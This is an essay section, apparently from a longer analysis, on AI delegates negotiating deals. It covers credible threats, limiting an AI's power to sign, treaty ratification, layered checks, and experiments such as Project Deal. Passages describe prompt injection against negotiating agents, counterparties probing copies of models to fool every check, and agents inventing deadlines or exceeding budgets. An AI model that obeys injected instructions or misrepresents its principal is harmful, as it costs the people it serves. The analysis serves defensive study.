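Better bargaining also makes extortion easier. If superintelligence lets parties write unbreakable contracts, it could also let them make fully credible threats. Will MacAskill describes groups that change their own goals, or bind themselves irrevocably, so that they will produce what others hate unless those others meet their demands.

Even a few threats could do great damage if the parties carry them out. A footnote to Forethought's essay supposes that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If bad things matter as much as good things, the value of the future falls by about 2 percentage points, because 1% of resources produces harm instead of good. If bad things matter 100 times as much, the harm outweighs all the good that the other 99% can produce.

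Victims can also lose heavily to threats that no one carries out. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with the best moral views may be the least willing to make threats, so they could surrender most of their resources to people who are more willing. This complicates Adelstein's proposal, because an AI with excellent values might bargain badly against a ruthless counterparty.

The law offers only partial help. Most countries punish threats to commit crimes, and courts can release people from contracts they signed under duress. But no legal system has yet drawn a line that rules out every threat to destroy what someone else values. Forethought takes this as a sign that drawing one objectively may be very difficult.

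MacAskill and Moorhouse answer in Forethought's essay that people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot, because on most of the moral views they consider, a small number of executed threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future. They would also give a small share of resources to moral views that are easy to satisfy, which could be enough to bring many of those views close to their best possible future. They admit that they haven't studied threats in depth, and they aren't sure that all parties would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that it would last. A ban would probably have to come before anyone had gained enough from threats to want to keep making them, so it would also be an early deal. The parties might have to negotiate it through the same delegates that extortionists would be trying to exploit.

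## The case for letting AI negotiate but not bind

The deceived delegates in the earlier examples did damage because their acceptance was final. When the developer lied about the neighbour's field, the landowner lost 40 as soon as her delegate agreed to 210. If the delegate had been allowed only to draft the deal, the landowner could have phoned the neighbour, learned that he wasn't selling, and refused to sign.

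Under this middle position, AI delegates draft settlements, and the principal commits only after checks that the delegates don't control. Delegates could still search far more widely for settlements than human diplomats, and a counterparty that fooled one of them would get only a non-binding draft. Deadline pressure would also be less effective, because a delegate that believes an offer will expire tonight still can't accept it.

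But a delegate can also lose value just by talking. If it reveals that the landowner would take anything above 200, the developer can offer 205 and refuse to go higher. Her right to say no is worth little at that point, because if she refuses, she keeps the field but gains nothing. The delegate therefore has to keep secrets well, no matter who signs the deal.

### Signing a treaty and being bound by it

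Diplomats already work under a similar arrangement, though they didn't always. When most Western states were monarchies, a ruler could bind the state without anyone else's approval, and so could an envoy carrying *full powers*, a document stating what the envoy had authority to agree to. According to *Treaty Signature* (Bradley, 2011), the monarch's ratification then only confirmed the envoy's authority. In the early twentieth century, some lawyers still held that a state had to ratify whatever its negotiator had signed within his instructions.

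The United States and revolutionary France broke with this practice by reserving, in their envoys' full powers, the right to decide after signature whether to ratify. Other governments objected, and American officials repeatedly had to explain their position. In 1819 John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, told the Spanish minister that under the US Constitution the full powers of American ministers "never are or can be unlimited". European governments eventually stopped protesting.

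Today a *definitive signature* binds the state, while a *simple signature* leaves it free to ratify or not. Many countries need time between signature and ratification because their legislature must approve a treaty the executive has negotiated. Bradley adds that a government may want that time even when no law requires it, to consider the treaty's implications and see how people at home react. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* notes that most routine bilateral treaties skip ratification and take effect on signature. So governments already give negotiators more power to bind the state when less is at stake.

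A signature has some legal force even before ratification. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose while deciding whether to ratify, although it can end this duty by making clear that it won't join. In 1928 an arbitral tribunal ruled against Turkey for seizing a Greek citizen's property after Turkey had signed a peace treaty with Greece but before the treaty took effect. Turkey had ratified by the time of the ruling, so the case is weak evidence about states that never ratify. Even so, a principal using an AI delegate would be wise to let it produce texts but not sign them.

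The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties also lets a state challenge its consent after ratification, if another negotiating state obtained that consent by fraud or if it rested on a basic factual error. A state can't plead error if the circumstances should have alerted it to the mistake, so a government that knew its AI delegate was easy to fool might have trouble using that ground. A successful challenge is useful only if someone can make the winner give back what it took. Nobody can do that after an irreversible settlement, so the checks have to come before the commitment.

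The comparison with diplomacy has a weakness. Senators who vote on a treaty are about as capable as the diplomats who wrote it, and can question them. Superintelligent delegates might draft a settlement that no one with the power to approve it could understand.

### Matching authority to what can be undone

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind offer a more general version of the diplomats' rule. They propose that an AI agent's authority should depend partly on the reversibility and verifiability of its task. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. An agent that drafts an email needs less supervision than one that sends it, and an agent that flags a database entry needs less than one that deletes the database. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can check a mathematical proof even if nobody trusts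 its author, whereas open-ended research requires either a trusted agent or extensive oversight.

Under their proposal, agents would have standing permission for routine, reversible work, and agents with a poor record would face a cap on the value of their transactions. For high-stakes work, an agent would get access only when a task required it and only for that task, with a person's approval where appropriate. This is meant to prevent what computer scientists call the *confused deputy* problem, in which an outsider tricks a program that holds valid credentials into misusing them. An exploitable AI negotiator with the power to sign agreements is open to the same trick, and the surest protection is not to give it that power.

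Long chains of agents, each passing work to the next, would have stopping points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or halt and ask a human for fresh authority. For a permanent settlement, only asking a human makes sense, because no payment would make up for the loss if the settlement were bad.

The proposal works less well for deals that are hard to verify. Tomašev and colleagues suggest breaking a hard-to-verify task into pieces until someone can check each one. That could work for the boundaries and deadlines in a treaty over star systems. But nobody has a test for whether a community gave up too much of what it holds sacred. Moral trades are hard to check and, at the largest scale, impossible to undo, so this scheme would control them most tightly but check them least reliably.

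Decision theory gives a further reason to delegate some tasks and keep others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows that a principal should let an agent decide everything only if the principal would defer to the agent's beliefs and their values match almost perfectly. The requirements for delegating a particular kind of problem are much weaker.

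Their example is a bet on rain. Suppose a woman will soon have the chance to buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. Her agent will put the chance at either 60% or 40%, and she knows these estimates are too timid, because it always rains when the agent says 60% and never when it says 40%. If she lets the agent decide, she will never do worse on average than if she used her own estimate, and she will do better at prices between 40 and 60 cents. But if the ticket costs 90 cents and the agent says 60%, it will turn down a ticket she would want. She can trust it with this kind of bet even though she would disagree with some of its choices.

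Searching for terms could be such a limited task, while an unrestricted power to sign is closer to deciding everything. But the theorem doesn't establish where to draw the line, and it allows an agent to bind its principal in some narrow area. Herrmann and colleagues also point out that a more capable agent faces different problems than its principal would have, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A delegate known to have signing power would attract counterparties who would never have approached its principal.

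### When an agent should go back to its user

Companies that sell AI agents face a smaller version of the same question. The Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (18 October 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is consulting law firms about how its agents should negotiate. NDTV Profit's summary of the report, *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, attributes the information to two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking. Anthropic declined to comment.

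One of them said the company was exploring "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. These would cover how often an agent should seek its user's guidance during a negotiation, and how wary it should be of the other side's AI without becoming paranoid. The other said the company had looked into having users sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. The French technology site Clubic compares this to the *mandat* in France's Civil Code, under which someone acting for another person cannot exceed the authority they were given. The document also resembles an envoy's full powers, although, as Clubic points out, an AI agent is not a legal person.

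According to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Realtid's Swedish account of the same story, Anthropic's researchers have also suggested that agents may need to be certified, as brokers are, and tested on whether they have understood their clients.

All this concerns price haggling, customer service disputes and salary offers, and no finished rules are public. If the account is right, though, at least one developer still considers it an open question when an agent should stop and ask, even for deals that people can mostly fix afterwards. Asking about every offer would save the user little work, but an agent that asks only when it notices something wrong won't ask when a counterparty has successfully deceived it. Before an irreversible settlement, the agent must therefore check with its principal whether or not it suspects a problem.

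### Three checks on a thousand deals

The argument for several checks is that a lie that gets past one may not get past the next. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose delegates bring back 1,000 drafts, 100 of which counterparties have manipulated. Each draft must pass three checks, perhaps a fixed limit on what the delegate may concede, a review by a separate AI system and a vote by the principal. Each check misses half of the manipulated drafts.

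If the checks fail independently, the first lets through 50 bad deals, the second 25 of those, and the third 12.5, or 1.25% of all deals. If all three checks miss the same deals, the second and third catch no more bad deals, and 50 get through, or 5% of the total.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose 20 of the 100 manipulated deals use a trick that fools every check. Each check also independently misses 30 of the other 80, so it still misses half overall. About 4 of those 80 get past all three checks. Adding the 20 that always pass gives about 24, nearly double the figure for independent checks. A fourth check of the same kind would reduce the total only to about 22, and no number of additional checks could bring it below 20.

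Suppose also that each of the 900 honest deals passes every check and gains the principal 1, while each bad deal loses the principal 50 because nobody can undo it. Refusing every deal would score 0, so signing is worthwhile only if the total is above that.

| How the checks fail | Bad deals that pass | Share of all deals | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100 | 10% | −4,100 |
| All miss the same deals | 50 | 5% | −1,600 |
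| One trick in five fools every check | 24 | 2.4% | −311 |
| Independently | 12.5 | 1.25% | +275 |

The checks help in every case, but on these numbers signing is better than refusing only if fewer than 18 bad deals in 1,000 get through. The middle position therefore depends on the checks failing for different reasons. Two AI systems built on the same model might miss the same problems, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that reliance on a few models could create a single point of failure. A person who approves a deal after reading the delegate's summary isn't independent of the delegate either.

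A counterparty will also look for tricks that fool every check. If it can get copies of the models that the principal uses, it can test stories on them until it finds one that fools them all. The counterparty therefore has some control over what share of its tricks fool every check.

The delegate must also have no hidden way to commit its principal, for example by persuading the person who holds the signing key. The principal must be willing to reject a draft even after months of work on it.

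### The reply from those who would wait

Someone who would rather wait can argue that the most dangerous row in the table is the one where a fifth of the tricks fool everyone. A principal with no checks would see the danger and refuse to deal. A principal that had three checks and wrongly assumed they were independent would expect to gain 275 and sign, but would lose 311, so it would be safer with no checks.

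Like the landowner who sold at 210, it also could not easily discover the mistake. Tests on small, reversible deals would help find ordinary faults, but a counterparty with a trick that got past every check would have good reason to save it for the largest settlement.

Tomašev and colleagues describe how human oversight can become nominal. People come to rely on automated suggestions, and if a system asks for their approval too often, they start approving without thinking. Organisations may also put a person in the chain mainly to take the blame. The researchers suggest making approval deliberately harder when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for instance by requiring a written justification.

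Permanent settlements would be rare, so the people who approve them should be less likely to grow careless from repetition. A legislature might vote on only one such treaty in a decade. The greater danger is that reviewers will trust the earlier checks too much, since each can assume that another would have caught anything serious.

### The reply from those who would delegate early

Checks also reject good deals. Suppose each of the three wrongly turns down 5% of honest deals, independently of the others. Then about 128 of the 900 honest deals fail at least one check, while the checks stop 87.5 bad deals. If a bad deal loses the principal only as much as a good one gains, the principal would do better with no checks. The checks become worthwhile once a bad deal loses about one and a half times what a good one gains. This is a strong objection to putting every purchase through three reviews,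 but a weak one where a mistake can't be undone, which is why the middle position needs the AI's authority to depend on how reversible a deal is.

Checking takes time and money. Tomašev and colleagues expect competing agents to skip expensive safety checks to be faster or cheaper, and they worry that poorer users may go without them. They propose mandatory minimum checks for some tasks. But nobody could impose such a minimum on great powers, and a government that reviewed every draft for a year might find that its rivals had already settled with one another.

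Ratification does the most harm to deals that depend on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose the two powers' delegates draft an even split of the 10,000 units in Forethought's example. While the legislatures study it, one side's chance of winning the race rises to 95%. That side would now want at least 6,310 units, so it won't ratify a treaty that gives it 5,000. The freedom to refuse protects a principal from a manipulated draft, but it also lets the principal's rival back out of an honest one.

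The powers could hold both votes quickly and on the same day, but that would leave little time to find out whether a delegate was deceived. Or each legislature could approve a range of acceptable terms before the talks began and let its delegate commit to anything within it. Any division that gave each side between 4,000 and 6,000 units might then bind both sides at once, and a counterparty that fooled the other delegate could take at most 1,000 units more than an even split.

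## How much counterparties can take from AI negotiators today

How tight a delegate's limits need to be depends on how much a counterparty could take without those limits. Researchers have begun to measure this by having AI agents haggle over real belongings, simulated purchases and supply contracts. They mostly compare what a weaker model gets for its principal with what a stronger model would have got in the same position. The difference is a similar kind of loss to the landowner's 40, though in most of these experiments the stronger side bargained better without using any special trick.

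### A marketplace in one office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) was a week-long market among 69 of the company's San Francisco employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees, who later exchanged the goods in person. These included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

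Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the four markets was real, an all-Opus one, and its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants didn't know which market was real or how the four differed. Because the same belongings went on sale several times, with the same instructions but sometimes a different model, Anthropic could measure the model's effect in dollars.

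For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. A broken folding bike fetched $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it to the same buyer. Haiku offered a lab-grown ruby at $40 and the buyer bargained it down to $35, while Opus opened at $60 and competing bids raised the price to $65. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Anthropic cautions that the price gaps may be slightly too large as a measure of bargaining skill, because Opus agents could also have found better opportunities.

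A couple of dollars is a large difference when the median price is $12, and comparing it with the price understates what the weaker side gave up. Suppose a seller would take $8 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $16. At a price of $12, each gains $4. If the seller's delegate gets $2.68 less, the seller's gain falls to $1.32, so a 22% cut in the price removes two-thirds of the seller's gain.

### Why the losers did not notice

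After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to rate each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Average ratings were almost exactly in the middle, at 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. People were slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, by about a fifth of a point out of seven, but a gap that small could easily be chance.

Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the bundles of goods and sales they ended up with, 17 preferred their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run. A split like that would often occur by chance, but with so few people it is weak evidence that nobody could tell the difference. Even if seven in ten people could recognise the better result, a test with 28 people would detect it only about half the time. The bundles also contained different goods, so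 someone might have preferred the Haiku run because they liked what it bought. The nearly identical fairness ratings are harder to explain by differences in the goods.

Anthropic showed the participants the results of all four markets, so they could compare the prices they got. Ordinary customers sell an item only once and have no such comparison. Someone who sells a bike for $38 is therefore no more likely to discover the loss than the landowner who sold her field for 210.

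### Deals that lose money outright

A delegate can also agree to something worse than no deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this early on in *The Automated but Risky Game*, using models that developers have since replaced. They had nine models buy and sell 50 products, including cars, electronics and property, with each model facing every other. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets. The researchers deliberately set some budgets below the seller's cost, in which case the agents should walk away.

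The researchers treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong negotiator. Weaker models selling to it took in 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 would have as the seller, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 took in 14% less. Weak buyers overpaid by only about 2%. These are percentages of the price, so the effect on profit is larger. If a product costs the seller 70% of its usual price, selling it for 14% less removes nearly half the profit.

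Some models also broke the limits their principals had set. The smallest model in the main test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, went over its budget in about 12% of cases and sold below cost in about 8%. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 1.7% and 0.5%.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used newer models and a harder problem. A shop and a supplier negotiate how much stock the shop will buy and the total it will pay. Only the shop knows whether demand will be high or low. Each unit costs the supplier 30 and sells in the shop for 60. The agents have up to ten rounds to agree and are instructed to refuse any deal that would lose money. In total, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba held 9,840 of these negotiations.

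In the main test, where each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the cheapest or oldest model from each company accepted a loss-making deal in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6% and the flagships in none. Most of the loss-making deals came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was in loss-making deals 36.2% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B 20%.

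In most of these errors, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn back. When demand is low, the shop's customers want 40 units on average, give or take about 10. If the shop orders 40, it sells only about 36 on average, because some stock stays on the shelf in a slow month and the shop runs out in a busy one. At 60 per unit, it earns about 2,160, so it loses about 140 if it paid 2,300 for the order. A buyer can easily miss this loss by assuming that all 40 units will sell, which would bring in 2,400 and leave a profit of 100.

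An AI negotiator may respect a reservation value it is given and still be very bad at calculating one. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini only had to compare a price with a budget, and it overspent in 0.36% of cases, the best result of the nine models. When it had to work out for itself which deals would lose money, it failed roughly a hundred times as often. The researchers counted failures differently in the two cases, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

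### Strong models that give most of the surplus away

A deal can be profitable and still give the counterparty nearly all the surplus, so the flagships' perfect record in the main test doesn't show that the problem is disappearing. Liang and Xu also paired the three companies' flagships with one another, and every pair always reached a deal. The table gives the seller's share of each 100 units of surplus. The diagonal comes from the main test, in which each model faced a copy of itself under the same conditions.

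| Seller | Against a GPT-5.2 buyer | Against a Gemini 3 Pro buyer | Against a Qwen3-Max buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 62 | 46 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 57 | 46 | 39 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 34 | 21 | 9 |

The buyer is the same within each column, so the differences come from the model that is selling. A principal that sent Qwen3-Max to sell to Gemini 3 Pro kept 21 out of every 100, when either of the other models would have kept 46. That shortfall is about 25, and against the other two buyers it is 28 and 32. By Liang and Xu's measure, Qwen3-Max is a flagship. Only three of the 480 deals it made selling to the other two companies' models lost money for anyone, so an audit for losses would have passed nearly all of them.

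The same model, Qwen3-Max, is a strong buyer. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, it gets 59, while a GPT-5.2 buyer gets 38. It also gets more than the other two models from a Gemini seller, and it gets 91 from a copy of itself. How exploitable a delegate is therefore depends on its role and its counterparty. A principal can't infer it from a ranking of the models' general capability, and a model that did well in one role during testing might do badly in another.

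Between two models from the same company, the stronger one won in both roles. Against a GPT-5.2 buyer, a GPT-5.2 seller kept 62 while the smaller GPT-5-mini kept 48. Both models got less as buyers facing a GPT-5.2 seller, with 38 for GPT-5.2 and 35 for GPT-5-mini. Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of model mattered much more for sellers than for buyers. In Anthropic's office market, it mattered about equally for both, so the imbalance may come from how the experimenters set up the talks.

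The flagships differed partly in how boldly they opened. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82–92% of the surplus in its first offer, which worked well against softer opponents. The models also identified a useful bluff without working out when to use it. A buyer whose shop has high demand can gain by pretending that demand is low. Liang and Xu used an AI classifier to look for this in the agents' reasoning, and it flagged about 14% of these buyers' turns. But the buyers did it least when they were impatient, which is when theory predicts they should do it most.

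### What instructions change

Telling an agent to bargain hard did not clearly improve prices in Anthropic's market, so better instructions may not make up for a weaker model. Some people told their agents to drive a hard bargain, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Sellers with aggressive agents got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid no less than anyone else. The agents did follow their instructions. For example, one man asked his to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it kept up the persona while closing its deals.

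In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade for one they would like. The researchers then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected an agent's bargaining results more than its instructions did.

The sequel also measured how well agents knew their principals. Each person ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with the one their agent had inferred from a five-minute chat. The agent put 61% of pairs of books in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. But it found that the market fell short mainly because agents lacked information about their principals, and secondarily because of how they traded. In the earlier market, one agent bought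 its principal the exact snowboard he already owned, without anyone tricking it. Even an agent that bargains skilfully can lose value for its principal if it bargains for the wrong thing.

Instructions mattered more in a competition that MIT researchers organised, which Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancing AI Negotiations*. 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations, and Liang and Xu cite a later total of 182,812.

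Vaccaro and colleagues found that agents instructed to be warm reached agreement more often. In the lease and job talks, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on several issues, these agents also earned more overall. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than others and dominant agents claimed more. A principal who most wants an agreement would therefore choose a different style from one who fears a bad agreement.

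Differences in setup help reconcile these results. The competitors practised against other agents, saw how their prompts performed and rewrote them before the final round, while most of Anthropic's employees gave a quick preference in an interview. When everyone uses the same model, there is also no difference in capability to mask the effect of the prompt. Anthropic itself notes that its result is in tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that how people prompt their agents affects what they get.

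The content of an instruction matters too. Liang and Xu told their agents how much each side would lose by waiting. A dollar one round later was worth 90 cents to a patient agent and 40 cents to the most impatient. Buyers took 71% of the surplus when they were patient and the seller was impatient, and 40% when the roles were reversed. Patience explained roughly ten times as much of the variation in how agents split the surplus as the model's tier did. Human principals don't have to tell their delegates how much they would really lose by waiting, so they can in effect choose how patient their delegates will be.

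So telling the delegate to "bargain hard" had little effect, while an instruction that changed which offers it would find acceptable had a large effect. The experiment overstates how well the second kind of instruction would work in practice, because both agents knew both sides' patience and believed it. A real counterparty would have no reason to believe a delegate that claimed it could wait indefinitely. The counterparty could also try to change which offers the delegate finds acceptable, by convincing it that its principal needs a deal soon.

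Even so, the delegates used only part of whatever advantage they had. Game theory predicts that the patient buyers in this experiment would take 91% of the surplus, 20 points more than they got, and that the impatient ones would take only 13%. All nine models reached splits closer to even than the theory predicts. Such a delegate helps a principal in a weak position, but a principal in a strong position gives up a fifth of the surplus even though no one has deceived its delegate.

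### Deliberate tricks

Few of the experiments above included a counterparty that tried to exploit a delegate's weaknesses. Some competitors in the MIT tournament did, through *prompt injection*, planting instructions for the other side's agent inside an ordinary-looking message. A language model receives both its principal's orders and its counterparty's messages as text, so it can mistake a message for an order. The trick worked against some agents, and Vaccaro and colleagues count it among the tactics that theories of human negotiation don't explain. But all the agents ran on the same small model, so the tournament doesn't show how well newer or larger models would resist.

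Sellers could also get buyers to overpay without lying, simply by asking for their budgets. In the consumer experiment, Zhu and colleagues told buyers not to reveal their budgets unless they had to, but many did when sellers asked early in the conversation. The sellers then quoted prices close to the budget, sometimes above the item's list price, and the buyers accepted without objecting. Every model except the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's newer ones overpaid in this way at least occasionally when its budget was generous.

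Buyers with large budgets also tended to accept the first offer they could afford. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Raising a delegate's spending limit to give it room to negotiate may therefore make it negotiate less.

People can exploit an AI agent too. *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded an agent to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. This is an anecdote about one agent and a group of people having fun, so it can't show how often such attempts succeed. But the agent lost everything, whereas agents in ordinary haggling between models lost some fraction of the gains. A principal can therefore infer little from an average loss in friendly markets about the worst a determined opponent could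 do.

### What should carry over to larger bargains

None of these experiments involved an unrepeatable bargain over values. The most realistic one had a median price of $12, and its traders were colleagues who would still have to work together afterwards. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. The larger sums in the other studies were simulated, and the talks lasted at most 30 rounds. Liang and Xu left out the approval steps and automatic checks that companies add to such systems, to see how the models behave on their own.

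Loss-making deals are the problem most likely to fade. The rate fell from about one in five among older models to almost none among newer ones, and software can check a contract against a known cost. But this is reassuring only for deals where somebody knows the cost. In a settlement over star systems, the AI negotiator or the party it represents would have to work out what having no agreement is worth. The weaker models got this sort of calculation wrong, and a counterparty would try to distort it.

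Better models won't necessarily close the gap between the two sides, because if both delegates improve equally, the weaker one is still weaker. Two governments could avoid part of the problem by using the same model, but even identical models didn't split the surplus evenly. When Qwen3-Max bargained with itself, the buyer got 91 out of 100. A treaty between value communities has no buyer or seller, so nobody knows which side would get that advantage.

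The size of these losses may not carry over to high-stakes bargains. A government negotiating over the long-run future would give its delegate far more than a ten-minute interview and would employ people to look for traps, which should reduce losses. But its counterparty would have far more reason to invest in finding tricks that work, and no experiment has tested which effect is stronger. The figures also don't show whether people would have done better in the same position, or whether a small disadvantage would grow over many deals.

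The losers' failure to notice would probably carry over to high-stakes bargains, and it may well be worse there. Anthropic's employees were trading familiar objects for dollars and could compare four outcomes. A moral trade over distant galaxies, like Victoria and Paul's trade, would have no market price, and nobody could run it again to compare. Each community would also depend on its delegate to understand what it cared about. In the closest test of that so far, which used ten books, agents put about three in five pairs in the right order.

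## Whether human negotiators are a safer baseline

Most of the losses described so far come from comparing one AI model with another. But if the landowner doesn't send an AI to sell her field, she will probably send a person, and people lose value too. Her AI delegate gained her 10, which is 40 less than a competent negotiator would have. If her real alternative was a lawyer who would have gained her only 20, she lost 10 by sending the AI.

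### Where people lose value

The best-documented human weakness is *anchoring*, in which the first number named influences later offers and the final price. If the developer opens at 205, the landowner's lawyer will start to think of reasons the field might be worth little, and will probably reply with a lower figure than he had planned. ESMT Berlin's *What makes a first offer successful in negotiations* (2025) describes a review by Hannes Petrowsky and colleagues that pooled 374 experiments with more than 16,000 participants. The correlation between opening offer and final outcome was 0.53, so the opening offer accounts for about 28% of the variation in outcomes.

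That figure may be too high for real talks. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School warns, in the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, that some earlier research left out negotiations that ended without a deal, an outcome that an aggressive opening offer makes more likely. Petrowsky's team accounted for this and found that anchoring weakens as the number of issues grows. Anchoring should therefore matter less in a treaty with hundreds of clauses than in the sale of a field.

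Replacing human negotiators with AI doesn't remove anchoring bias. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) found that opening offers influenced AI negotiators much as they influence people, though a reasoning model was less susceptible. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that anchoring persisted in frontier models across 100 simulated sales.

Vanity and overconfidence are harder to measure, but diplomatic history has clear cases. In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to discuss Hitler's claim to the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word", and told her he had reportedly impressed Hitler. Two weeks later, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the region. Chamberlain had other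 reasons to avoid war, including Britain's unfinished rearmament, so his misjudgment may not have decided the outcome. But he still trusted an impression he had formed in a few hours, even though he had professional diplomats to advise him.

In March 1939 Hitler kept Emil Hácha, the ailing 66-year-old president of Czechoslovakia, waiting until after one in the morning for a meeting. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague, Hácha collapsed, and a doctor revived him with an injection. At about four Hácha signed his country over to German protection. German troops were already moving, so a well-rested man might have signed too. An AI delegate would not have collapsed, but it would have faced the same military threat.

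Human delegates also have interests of their own. An estate agent on a 2% commission who gets the buyer to pay another $10,000 earns only $200 more. That may not be worth another week's work, so the agent has a reason to recommend a quick sale. An AI delegate earns no commission, but it can misrepresent its principal in other ways. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) checks for agents that present a flexible preference as an absolute limit, invent deadlines, or lose track of which offers are still open, among other problems.

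### One game, three kinds of player

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares people and AI under identical conditions. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player knew what the chips were worth to them but not to the others. They took turns, nine in all, offering chips of one colour for chips of another, and kept any gain as real money.

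The researchers then gave the same starting positions to two language models from 2024 and to a Bayesian program they wrote for the game. The program lists how much each rival might value each colour and crosses off any values that an acceptance or refusal rules out. It then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain. The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain each kind of group captured.

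| Colours of chip | People | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 60% | 69% | 42% | 74% |
| Three | 59% | 62% | 42% | 80% |
| Four | 54% | 54% | 37% | 73% |

The differences in results between people and GPT-4o could easily be due to chance, but the two bargained very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, and many said afterwards that they cared about fairness. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for. In the three-colour game, human proposers gained about $1.21 on average from an accepted proposal, while GPT-4o gained $0.44 and the Bayesian program $3.17.

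Equal totals don't show that GPT-4o was as hard to exploit as a person, because each kind of player faced only its own kind. Whatever one copy of GPT-4o gave away, another copy received, so concessions didn't lower the group's total. Against a greedier counterparty, the same concessions would cost the principal money. Qian and colleagues warn that language models might systematically concede too much in adversarial talks.

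### People against a newer model

Direct contests between humans and AI give a better idea of who would take value from whom. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students bargain with OpenAI's GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When the only issue was the price of a property, the students kept 39.7% of the surplus across 68 sessions. The student was always the seller, though, so the role may explain some of the gap.

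In a job negotiation with several issues, the students got 53.8% across 40 sessions, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They had just been coached to trade concessions on one issue for gains on another. A treaty would resemble the job negotiation more than the property sale, so trained people might match a model like GPT-5 in treaty talks.

Some models negotiate less well than people. Pairs of students negotiating a job offer captured 87% of the possible joint gain on average, compared with 96% for two copies of GPT-5 and 80% for two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. With software that made them track the talks and plan each round, all the models reached at least roughly the students' level. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), sellers running on small OpenAI models often revealed their reservation values early, against instructions, while people settled at the midpoint of the range.

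### Adviser, coach or delegate

A principal could also send a person with AI help. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play the chip game three times, with a different kind of help each time:

- An Adviser suggested a move, which the player could send, edit or ignore.
- A Coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- A Delegate chose a move and made it, and the player could not veto it.

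Players could also ignore the AI on any turn. All three helpers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. That model had traded poorly in the earlier study, but with better instructions, groups of only AI agents captured 59.5% of the possible gain, compared with 53.7% for people. The researchers call this superhuman, though a lead of about six points is modest.

Groups with access to the Delegate captured 8.4 percentage points more than groups without AI. The Coach added 2.6 points and the Adviser 0.6, yet 44% of players said they would choose the Adviser in future and only 19% the Delegate. Even the Delegate's result is uncertain. If it made no real difference, a gap that large would appear about 3% of the time, or 10% after adjusting for the three kinds of help tested. The groups without AI also came from the earlier study, so access to help wasn't randomly assigned.

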